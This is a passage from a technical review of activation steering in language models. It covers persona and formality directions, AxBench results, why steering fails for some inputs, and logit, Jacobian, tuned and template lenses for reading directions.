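Kialy and colleagues built an informal direction from slang features, and adding it made text more casual in languages they had not used when building it.

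### Steering only a few attention heads

Adding the direction at a different location in the model might damage the text less. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for six personas, including humorous, passionate and evil ones, by contrasting answers under instructions to adopt the persona with answers under neutral instructions. They had a model rate persona and coherence from 0 to 100.

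Steering the residual stream strengthened the personas but made the text incoherent. Coherence collapsed sooner when steering pushed the model towards an extreme persona than when it pushed the model back to neutral behavior.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produce the personas. For each head in a layer, they computed its contribution to the difference between the two means, then multiplied this by the layer's total difference to measure how much the head contributed to the overall direction. Three heads in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B ranked near the top for all six personas, as did three heads in layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off such heads in Qwen sharply reduced the personas, even when the prompt asked for them, and left coherence and general knowledge almost unchanged.

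Izawa and colleagues compared steering locations by the average persona score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the score was 17.8 when steering the residual stream at the end of the layer and 60.7 when steering the three heads. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 tests in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

Izawa and colleagues explain that the residual stream mixes information from all earlier layers, so steering it amplifies unrelated noise. But in these two models, a head's output is multiplied by a fixed matrix and added to the stream. Adding a vector to three heads is therefore the same as adding some other vector to the residual stream just after that attention layer. The advantage of steering heads must come from a cleaner direction, since a researcher could add that direction to the stream and get the same text.

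None of the six personas is a register, though humor and passion are ways of writing. Evil and hallucination concern what the model says. The same heads may or may not matter for formality. In two larger models, the researchers found such heads in several layers, so the finding of three important heads in a single layer may not generalize.

### How broken text can pass for informal text

Most studies of style steering score style with a trained classifier, a language model judge, or human raters. Any of these can misclassify damaged text as casual, because casual writing also has fragments, repetition and missing words.

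A classifier learns from well-formed examples of both styles. In the data that Scalena and colleagues used, "Are you posing a rhetorical question?" is formal and "Sounds like a rhetorical question :)", which has no subject, is informal. A classifier that learns to treat missing words as a sign of informality may give a high informality score to text that has merely become ungrammatical.

Word-based scores have similar problems and can fail to measure register. For example, Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score counts adverbs as casual and nouns as formal. "Sadly sadly sadly" therefore gets 0, the most casual score possible, and a text that only repeats a noun gets 100, the most formal.

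A model judge can give a broken answer a low formality rating simply because the answer contains nothing formal. The results of Wang and colleagues for informal steering show how much judges and classifiers can disagree:

| Method | Fluency, judge (1–10) | Formality, judge (1–10) | Probability of "formal", classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 8.08 | 2.30 | 0.32 |
| Causal-Steer | 7.73 | 2.22 | 0.20 |
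| Interpolation between fine-tuned models | 7.70 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Representation engineering | 6.68 | 2.80 | 0.72 |
| Inference-time intervention | 5.12 | 2.71 | 0.78 |

The judge rated the answers from all five methods as very informal. The classifier gave the same result for the three most fluent methods but labeled answers from the other two mostly formal. The judge may have rated those answers informal because they were disfluent, or the classifier may have mislabeled them as formal because they were unlike its training data. Human ratings of the same answers would help settle this.

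People can also misread a string of fragments as chatty, and they disagree with one another. In the study by Diallo and colleagues, the reliability of a single reader's ratings was between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five emotions for which steering worked, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging ten readers raised it to between 0.71 and 0.87. Readers also noticed side effects that the automatic classifier missed. For example, they found texts steered towards fear sadder, while the classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed flat or fell.

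Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between human and classifier ratings, ranging from 0.157 for surprise to 0.985 for disgust. The calculation uses emotion ratings, although the abstract presents the result as agreement about text quality. Each correlation compares only eight averages, one per strength, so a high value mainly means that both sets of ratings rise with the strength. It doesn't show that the classifier can replace readers for individual texts.

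Measuring fluency separately can reveal this damage, but common measures can miss it. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by less than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even when the direction was added strongly enough to make the text incoherent. Perplexity didn't track coherence reliably either.

Scalena and colleagues use a version of perplexity that does not separate style from fluency. They take an answer that the unsteered model wrote after seeing examples of the style, and measure how improbable it is under the steered model, so lower scores are better. In a test where the goal was Italian answers, steering only the first token produced fluent English and scored 26.75, while strong constant steering produced nonsense made of Italian words and scored 5.09. A language detector would probably also have classified the nonsense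 as Italian.

It would be better to compare styles only among texts of similar coherence, as Izawa and colleagues do with their threshold of 80. Researchers could also measure the bias directly by deleting and repeating words in formal texts until they are as incoherent as the steered ones, then scoring the original and damaged versions. Any drop in the formality score would be an error of the scoring method.

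### AxBench: good at detection, poor at steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the difference of means with many other methods, including prompting, in *AxBench*. They tested two layers in each of two Google Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from automatically generated descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

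In the detection test, a method had to tell texts with the concept from texts without it, including difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction and bring in the concept. A judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

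score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero in any category scores 0. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and used the best one on the other half. The averages over both models are:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
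| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference of means had the highest detection score, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector for detection and steering together. For steering, prompting with instructions that another language model wrote for each concept beat every method that adds a vector. Fine-tuning came second, scoring 0.615 to 0.741 depending on the variant. ReFT-r1 did best among the steering vectors.

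If the harmonic mean applies to each answer, the steering score of 0.239 implies that most steered answers received at least one zero. An answer without a zero scores between 1 and 2, so only 12% to 24% of the answers can have avoided one. For prompting, the same reasoning gives 45% to 89%.

The gap also grew with model size. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the difference of means scored 0.24 on both. Current models are much better at following instructions than either Gemma model, so the gap has probably widened since.

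The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half that of the difference of means. This fits the earlier point that the best direction for classification need not be a good one for editing.

The detection scores need some caution because the two groups of examples differed in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, and the Gemma model wrote those without it. The instructions for the first group matched the concept's genre (text, code or maths), while those for the second came from all genres. A difference of means between the groups therefore includes the difference between the two models' writing and sometimes a difference in genre. A classifier based only on word counts reached 0.914, so a method could do well in this test without representing anything beyond vocabulary. The same confounds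 may have made the steering vectors worse.

### What AxBench means for style

AxBench tests few styles, and Wu and colleagues note that its descriptions are skewed towards individual tokens and tend to miss more abstract features. A model that has to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about something else will often fail to follow the user's instruction, whereas a model can write formally about anything. The difference of means may therefore do better on formality than its AxBench score of 0.239 suggests.

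But prompting should have the same advantage, since "write formally" is an easy instruction to follow. For any style with a familiar name, prompting is the sensible default until a direct comparison shows that steering works better.

Steering is easier to justify when the strength of a style matters. Konen and colleagues point out that instructions change style in steps, from "positive" to "very positive", while α can take any value. The readers' ratings support this for emotions, as most rose gradually with steering strength. In *Causal-Steer*, formality also rose roughly in proportion to α over a wide range. But the useful range of α depends on the style and the prompt, so α would need calibrating for each use.

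Steering may also help when a model has to meet several requirements at once. When Scalena and colleagues gave Mistral 7B examples that were both informal and in another language, it mostly adopted the language and ignored the informality. Several of the steering methods produced both. However, the prompts they compared against steering contained only examples, and an explicit instruction to be informal might have been enough.

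Adding a style direction is most promising when people can recognize the style in examples but struggle to describe it. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate individual literary translators. They used novels in seven languages, each with two professional translations into English. Trained classifiers could tell the two human translations and the models' own apart with an average accuracy of 86%.

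When the prompt only asked for a translation, the classifiers attributed 8% to 10% of the models' translations to the intended translator. When the prompt also included 20 of the translator's passages, the share rose to 24% to 32%, and translation quality didn't fall. A linear probe on the models' middle-layer activations could predict with about 95% accuracy whether the classifier would label the upcoming translation as human or machine.

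The researchers then compared prompts with several forms of steering. One added the difference of means between 20 human translations and the model's own versions, at a strength of 2. Another strengthened sparse autoencoder features typical of the translator and weakened those typical of the model. They report that the autoencoder method came closer to the intended style than the others, again without a loss of quality. It also needed less computation than prompting with examples, because the model didn't have to read 20 passages before every translation.

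This is evidence for steering in general more than for the difference of means, which was one of the weaker methods. Both forms of steering also contrast a human translator with a machine, so part of the improvement could come from the output sounding more human. Contrasting the two human translators of the same novel would isolate personal style better.

All of these uses require access to the model's activations. People who can reach a model only through a company's chat window or API usually can't add a vector, so they have to rely on the prompt.

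## Why does steering work for some attributes and inputs and fail for others?

Most steering studies report averages, which can hide inputs where steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In a study of 36 behaviors, this happened for about a third of the inputs, and for half of them with some behaviors.

### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Braun and colleagues tested steering on Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from 2023, for 36 behaviors, each with its own set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. One question about impatience offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and choosing the 10 dollars counts as impatient. For each behavior, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of 32 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions.

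They measured the effect using the model's scores for the two answer tokens:

m = score of the answer that shows the behavior − score of the other answer

effect = m with steering − m without steering

Suppose the impatient answer scores 1 and the patient one 3, so m is −2. If steering changes the scores to 2 and 2.5, m rises to −0.5 and the effect is 1.5. The patient answer is still more likely, but the odds of the impatient answer relative to it are about 4.5 times (e^1.5) what they were. If steering lowers m instead, its effect is the opposite of what was intended, and Braun and colleagues call the question anti-steerable.

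About a third of all questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, extends this analysis and ranks the behaviors by how steeply the average m rises as the strength goes from −1.5 to 1.5. For the six most steerable behaviors, the average effect was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the type of prompt used to compute the vector, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some prompt types.

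Behaviors that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy with the others. For individual questions, agreement between prompt types was much weaker and sometimes negative. If one vector pushes the model's answer to a question the wrong way, another vector for the same behavior may still push it the right way, so it's hard to call any input unsteerable.

Some of these failures may be specific to multiple-choice questions. According to Braun's thesis, earlier work by Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to models' bias towards particular answer tokens. For instance, a vector that pushes the model towards "Yes" can steer it away from the behavior on questions where "No" is the answer that shows the behavior.

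### Two predictors of successful steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the contrast set that predict how well a vector steers. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual pair differences and their mean, v. The other is the discriminability index d′, which compares the distance between the two groups along v with their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½ (variance₊ + variance₋))

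This is the same separation in standard deviations that the earlier comparison of classifiers used.

Suppose two contrast sets each have four pairs of casual and formal texts, and activations have only two numbers. In both sets v points along the first number, so a text's position along v is simply its first number:

| | Consistent set | Scattered set |
|---|---|---|
| Pair differences | (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 1), (3, −1) | (3, 1), (3, −1), (−1, 3), (−1, −3) |
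| Mean difference v | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Cosine similarities with v | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95, −0.32, −0.32 |
| Directional agreement | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Casual texts along v | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |
| Formal texts along v | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 1, 1 |
| d′ | 3/1 = 3 | 1/1 = 1 |

All eight differences have the same length, but those in the scattered set partly cancel. Two of them point slightly away from v, so adding v to those casual texts moves them further from their formal versions.

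The two measures can also diverge. If the casual texts in the consistent set were at 0, 0, 6 and 6, the formal ones would be at 3, 3, 9 and 9. Agreement would still be 0.95, but d′ would fall to 1 because the texts within each style vary so much.

Across the 36 behaviors, higher values of both measures went with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. The thesis also reports that typical pair differences were about twice as long as v for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all differences have the same length, directional agreement equals the length of v divided by that length. Agreement would then be roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and less than 0.25 for the least steerable, both far below the value of 1 that a perfectly consistent direction would give.

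The differences varied in length about as much, relative to their average length, for steerable behaviors as for unsteerable ones. The thesis concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences point in different directions, and less because inputs need different steering strengths.

This evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one layer. A behavior that steers poorly at layer 13 might steer well at another layer. The thesis suggests that a coherent linear representation of a behavior could be the common cause of high agreement, good separation and successful steering.

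High agreement also doesn't guarantee good steering. The pair differences agreed much more closely with the prompt types that had instructions for and against the behavior but no answer. For most behaviors, a vector from 10 pairs was almost the same as the vector from the full set. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. A likely reason for the high agreement is that every pair contained the same two instructions, so every difference included whatever those instructions added. A style contrast based on "write formally" and "write casually" could have high agreement for the same reason.

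### What this suggests about formality and register

None of the 36 behaviors is a style, so applying these results to formality is an inference. Formality probably has lower agreement than a narrow behavior because there are many ways to make a text formal. A writer can replace "can't" with "cannot", choose "purchase" over "buy", turn "we decided" into "the decision", or spell out who "he" is. Each of these changes may move the activations in a different direction.

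Suppose every pair difference is the sum of a shared formality component of length 1 and a component of length 2 that depends on how the writer made the text formal. If the second components are perpendicular to the first and average out over many pairs, v is the shared component and the agreement is 1/√(1² + 2²) ≈ 0.45, close to the estimate for the most steerable behaviors. If the shared component has length 0.5 instead, agreement falls to 0.24, closer to the estimate for the least steerable ones.

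The formality experiments in the previous section suggest that the shared component is large enough to be useful, at least on average. But the averages don't show how many answers became less formal when steered towards formality. Register as a whole is probably harder to steer than formality, because register isn't a single scale.

Small contrast sets inflate agreement because each difference contributes to the mean it is compared with. Even if n differences have equal length and are all perpendicular to one another, their agreement with the mean is 1/√n. This is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.38 for seven, the number Lyu and colleagues used for their formality direction.

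A confound can also raise agreement: if the formal version is always longer, all the differences will share a length component. A better test would group the pairs by how they were made formal, compute v from one group, and measure its agreement with the others. If a vector computed from pairs that differ only in contractions also agrees with pairs that differ in sentence structure, it probably captures something more general than contractions.

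### Why a readable attribute may not be steerable

Steering may fail because v consists mostly of a by-product that later layers ignore, which is an old worry about probes. Suppose a model stores a count of long words in the first number of its activations but uses only the second number to choose between formal and casual words. If formal texts are on average 4 higher on the first number and 0.2 higher on the second, then v = (4, 0.2). A probe may classify texts very accurately along v, but adding v changes the number that affects word choice by only 0.2.

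In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested whether difference-of-means steering works when a concept is already aligned with the model's output. Billa measured alignment by applying the unembedding matrix to an intermediate layer (the logit lens) and counting how often the correct answer scored highest. Across 24 concepts in each of five models, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect.

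The layer also mattered. When Gemma 2 2B had to continue sequences such as the days of the week, a small trained network could extract the next item from layer 5 more than 90% of the time. The logit lens could not recover it before layer 18, and steering with a simple vector at layer 13 had no effect, even though the information was already present at layer 5.

These tasks all have single-token answers, so output alignment is a natural predictor of whether steering works. Close to the output, adding a vector that raises a token's score makes that token more likely almost by definition. Formality slightly changes the probabilities of many tokens, so output alignment may not predict whether steering works for it.

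Steering doesn't always require output alignment either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. Some steered with over 90% accuracy even though the logit lens mapped them to incoherent tokens. The reverse, where the logit lens could decode the task but the vector failed to steer, occurred in only 3 of 72 cases. A formality vector might likewise steer through its effect on later layers, even if the logit lens doesn't map it to recognisably formal tokens.

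The direction may also overlap with information the model needs for other purposes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied errors on medical questions. Probes could detect a signal for these errors, but a fixed steering vector didn't correct them, and the probe's confidence on a question didn't correlate with the effect of steering (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal was shared with task-relevant activity, and erasing it reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Steering for formality could have a similar problem if the formality direction overlaps with information about the text's content.

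Steering can also produce activations unlike any that later layers received in training, which Braun's thesis lists as a possible cause of incoherent output. This can happen even at moderate strengths if normal activations lie on a curve. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, with casual texts at (1, 0) and formal ones at (0, 1), so v = (−1, 1). Adding v to a casual text gives the formal position, but adding half of v gives (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the circle. Adding v to a text that is already formal gives (−1, 2), which is far outside it.

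### A speech model that steering broke

*What is written in the activations*, an unreviewed August 2026 report from the non-profit research organisation LAION, gives an extreme example of the gap between reading an attribute from a model's activations and steering it. The report studies a model that generates speech for voice acting. The attributes concern how the voice sounds, so the study tests spoken style rather than a direction between the speech and text channels.

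The researchers trained small networks to predict ratings of recordings from the model's activations. The predictions accounted for 82% of the variance in 57 voice qualities, such as pace and breathiness, and 43% of the variance in 40 emotions. Predictions from only the speaker, language and duration accounted for 20% of the variance in voice qualities and 5% in emotions. No speaker appeared in both the training and test data, so the networks couldn't succeed by memorising voices.

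For steering, they used the difference of means between the recordings rated in the top 1% and the bottom 1% for an emotion, after selecting for quality in both groups. They scaled each addition relative to the activation, so a strength of 0.5 means that the added vector is half as long as the activation. They then compared the results at layer 20 with those for random directions:

| Strength | Word error rate, emotion direction | Emotion percentile, emotion direction | Word error rate, random direction | Emotion percentile, random direction |
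|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 2.07 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The word error rate is the number of transcription errors divided by the number of words in the script, so a rate near 1 means the speech was essentially unintelligible. Even the weakest steering made the speech unintelligible, and so did negative strengths. None of the strengths in the table made it more emotional.

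Steering towards higher recording quality gave the output perfect automatic percentile scores for genuineness and for how naturally sounds such as sighs blended into the speech, but these scores were misleading. At the highest strength, the raw ratings were only 1.31 out of 6 and 1.97 out of 10. The conversion to percentiles was based on real speech and failed on audio that no longer resembled it. This is a more severe version of the error in which a classifier labels broken text as informal.

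LAION offers four possible explanations, none of which it has tested conclusively:

- The directions came from averages over many moments of audio, but the researchers added them at every moment.
- The activations came from the model following real recordings, while steering took place as it generated its own speech.
- Small errors in the model's audio codes may ruin speech more easily than small errors in word choice ruin text.
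- The emotion directions pointed partly away from recording quality, with a cosine similarity of −0.75. But removing the quality component didn't prevent the collapse.

The first two explanations also apply to many text experiments, where steering often works, so neither seems sufficient by itself. The additions may simply have been too large for this model, since adding random directions also destroyed the speech. LAION describes 0.5 as small by the standards of text steering, but it is half the length of the activation, and the researchers tested nothing between 0 and 0.5. The experiment therefore shows only that the emotion directions failed at the strengths tested, and smaller additions might still work.

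### How much depends on the model?

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. None of them adds a difference of means, so the results bear only indirectly on style vectors. The closest method, function vectors, reached at least 90% of the model's five-shot accuracy in only 20% of model-task pairs. Searching for better layers, strengths and numbers of attention heads raised that share to 52%. The best layer varied widely, and no difference in architecture clearly explained why some models were harder to steer.

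Whether a difference-of-means vector works may depend more on the attribute than on the model. According to Braun's thesis, Tan and colleagues found a strong correlation between which behaviors were steerable in Llama 2 and which were steerable in a Qwen model. Billa likewise found that output alignment in Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in larger Qwen and Llama models, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88. Tests on a small model may therefore help show whether an attribute is worth trying to steer, but the layer and strength probably have to be chosen again for each model.

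## How is a direction projected onto the vocabulary?

Billa applied the unembedding matrix to activations in the middle of a model to predict where steering works. Multiplying a direction by the same matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Ideally, for a formality direction, words like "therefore" would score high and words like "gonna" would score low.

### The logit lens

Let h be the final residual stream vector and W_U the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. The model rescales h before multiplying it by W_U, but the derivation is simpler without that step. If someone adds αv to h, the scores become

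W_U(h + αv) = W_U h + αW_U v

The first term is the old scores, so the change is αW_U v. This change doesn't depend on h, and α only affects its size and sign, so the list W_U v describes the direction by itself. The entry for a token with row u in W_U is u · v.

Researchers often apply the same formula to a direction from an earlier layer, a method called the logit lens. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this treats the remaining layers as if they passed the vector on unchanged.

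Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation and three tokens in its vocabulary, and the formality direction is v = (1, 0):

| Token | Row u | Length of row | Score u · v | Cosine similarity with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| therefore | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| gonna | (−0.5, 0.1) | 0.51 | −0.50 | −0.98 |
| wolf | (0.7, 3) | 3.08 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The word "wolf" has the highest raw score, but only because its row is so long. Most of that length comes from the second number, where v is zero. Cosine similarity divides the score by the row's length, which puts "therefore" clearly first.

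The raw score predicts how much adding v changes each token's score, and in this simplified model v raises "wolf" the most. The cosine measures how closely v resembles the token's own direction, which is usually more helpful for working out what v represents. However, ranking by cosine can also put tokens with very short rows near the top, even though v barely changes their scores.

### What the logit lens leaves out

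The rescaling step makes the effect of v depend on the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes it as

norm(h) = Γh / r(h)

where r(h) is the typical size of the numbers in h (their root mean square) and Γ multiplies each number by a learned factor, its gain. Adding v changes r(h) as well as h.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), all gains are 1, and the model rescales every vector to length 1. The activation becomes (0.6, 0.8). Steering with α = 1 changes the original activation to (4, 4), which is rescaled to (0.71, 0.71). The score of "therefore" rises from 0.52 to 0.57, and the score of "gonna" falls from −0.22 to −0.28. But the score of "wolf", which was at the top of the raw list, falls from 2.82 to 2.62, because the activation already pointed strongly towards "wolf" and adding v turned it away from that direction.

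A direction can also raise one token's logit more than any other's and still leave that token improbable, as weak casual steering did with "lol" in the greeting example.

For a direction from the middle of a model, the largest omission is usually the later layers. They may amplify v, turn it in another direction or ignore it. Suppose that they keep both numbers but subtract 0.3 times the first from the second:

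J = [[1, 0], [−0.3, 1]]

Jv = (1, −0.3)

The scores are now 0.54 for "therefore", −0.53 for "gonna" and −0.20 for "wolf". "Therefore" has the highest raw score as well, and adding v at this layer lowers the logit for "wolf" instead of raising it.

### The Jacobian lens

The later layers of a real model are not linear, so no single matrix describes them exactly. But for a particular text, a small enough change in the activation has an approximately linear effect on the final vector. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this linear approximation. Each entry is the change in one number of the final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation.

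Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic used this in July 2026 to define the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or any later one. The average covers all such pairs in 1,000 passages that resemble the text used to train language models, each 128 tokens long. The scores for a direction v are W_U J_ℓ v, and the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

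The Jacobian is averaged over many passages because a Jacobian from one passage mixes the model's general disposition to produce a word with its use of the concept in that passage. Later positions are included because an activation can contribute to a word that the model writes only several tokens later.

The J-lens averages Jacobians for the final vector, which *REVEAL* (2026) notes is not the same as averaging the effects on the token scores, because the effect of the final normalisation varies with the context. The J-lens is also an approximation for small changes, so it should predict weak steering better than strong steering, where the added vector may be half as long as the activation.

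Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when an average of such local approximations describes the later layers well. Let y be the average of the final vectors from the current position onwards, and treat it as a function of the activation h. If activations are normally distributed, then

J_ℓ = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

which is the slope of the best linear prediction of y from h. Real activations aren't normally distributed, and even the best linear prediction misses any curvature. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger the further a layer was from the output. This may be why J-lens lists from early layers are hard to interpret.

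Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Many of these pairs are close together, and the rest involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many other positions. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at recovering concepts. A J-lens list for a style direction therefore probably reflects the direction's effect on the next few words more than its effect on the whole passage.

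### J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues call these rows J-lens vectors. A model has more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can usually reproduce any activation. They define J-space more narrowly, as the set of weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but they usually allow at most 25 vectors, since about that many seemed to be meaningfully active at once.

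Researchers can also describe a direction v by finding a small set of J-lens vectors whose sum is close to v, rather than by ranking all the tokens. A ranked list may contain "limit", "limits" and "Limit" because their vectors are so similar. A sparse sum needs only one of them and can use its remaining terms for whatever that one doesn't explain.

In the example, the J-lens vectors are (0.54, 0.2) for "therefore", (−0.53, 0.1) for "gonna" and (−0.2, 3) for "wolf". The best one-term sum for v is 1.63 times the vector for "therefore", which accounts for 88% of v's squared length. The vector for "gonna" can't contribute because it would need a negative coefficient. To describe the casual end, the researcher has to decompose −v separately, and "gonna" then accounts for 97% of the squared length. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) interprets a direction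 using both a sparse sum and the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens.

Real directions fit much less well than this two-dimensional one. Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each concept by taking the activation after a request such as "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the mean over 100 other concepts. The best sum of 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. The token list for a difference-of-means direction may likewise describe only a small part of that direction.

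That small part can still have a large effect. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers tried to replace the model's choice with another item by swapping one part of the concept vectors at a time. Swapping the J-space part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest at the same strength did so in 5%. The experiment tested naming a concept, so the part outside J-space could matter more for a formality direction, which doesn't need to make the model name anything.

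### Lenses that learn from predictions

The tuned lens also replaces the later layers with a linear map, but learns the map from data. For each layer, training adjusts a matrix A and a vector b so that the probabilities computed from W_U norm(Ah + b) match the model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible.

This objective rewards a tuned lens for using correlations between the activation at one position and those at other positions, which also affect the output. A Jacobian instead measures how the output changes when only one activation changes. Suppose the tuned lens's training data contain many formal legal texts, and at some layer the model has encoded that a text is formal but not yet that it's about law. The tuned lens may then learn to map formality to "plaintiff". The J-lens would do this only if moving the activation towards "formal" makes the model more likely to write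 "plaintiff".

The tuned lens's vector b cancels out when projecting a direction, because it is the same with and without v. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix changes almost nothing, and the lens predicts better than the logit lens only because of b. For a direction from these layers, the two lenses would therefore give nearly the same list.

All of these lenses score single tokens, which is a problem for longer words and phrases. The template lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe in the same paper, has an entry for each of about 12,700 common words, however many tokens they contain. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The researchers average the model's activations at the end of these passages and compute

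t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all the passages. This is the regularised discriminant direction from the section on computing directions, and it separates contexts where w comes next from other contexts.

The template lens also learns from correlations, which could mislead someone studying style. Claude had instructions to vary the register of the passages, but a passage that leads naturally to "gonna" will rarely be formal. The entry for "gonna" therefore probably includes the casual tone of the passages before it. A formality direction would then give "gonna" a low score because the direction differs from casual contexts, even if adding it didn't change how often the model writes "gonna".

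### How well the lenses perform

Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for intermediate concepts, which the model has to work out on the way to an answer but which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one question, for instance, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The results depended strongly on depth, given here as a percentage of the way through the model:

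| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |
| 38–58% | Starts to recover intermediate concepts | Mostly fails | Mostly gives the likely output |
| 62–92% | Recovers them | Recovers many of them | Mostly gives the likely output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

On the Mars question, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below 58% depth it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

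The researchers tested each lens on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, measuring how high the concept ranked in the lens's list. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhymes and spelling errors. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost none of the concepts in the word-association and rhyme prompts, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

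They also tested whether the model uses the directions that each lens finds. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens direction. Swapping one concept for another along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often, in models of three sizes. The tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, as expected from its training, and the J-lens was the worst.

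The researchers who designed these tests also invented the J-lens, and every intermediate concept in the tests was a single token, which suits the J-lens. The causal results are still good evidence that it finds directions the model uses. None of the six test sets concerns style, and formality has no obvious token to look for, as a concept like "Mars" does. Gurnee and colleagues themselves consider the logit lens very useful in later layers, so it's a reasonable choice there if no J-lens is available. However, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), earlier work found that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

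A separate set of 126 multi-step questions had intermediate concepts that were one to four tokens long. The template lens worked about equally well for all lengths, while the J-lens got much worse as the concepts got longer. But the template lens sometimes jumped ahead to the answer, like the tuned lens, and a few words appeared repeatedly in its lists for no apparent reason.

### Choices that change the list

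**Layer.** Each lens is specific to one layer, so it has to match the layer where the researcher computed the direction. Lists from the first third of a model are unlikely to mean much, and those from the last few layers mostly concern the next token. It's best to choose the layer before looking at any lists, because someone who compares 30 layers will probably find one with a convincing list. *U-Space* uses the layer two-thirds of the way through every model, for example layer 40 of 60.

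Layer numbering is easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's published code, "layer 20" means the residual stream after block 20, but in other software it may mean the stream before that block. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* describes four attempts that got conventions like this wrong and still gave plausible results.

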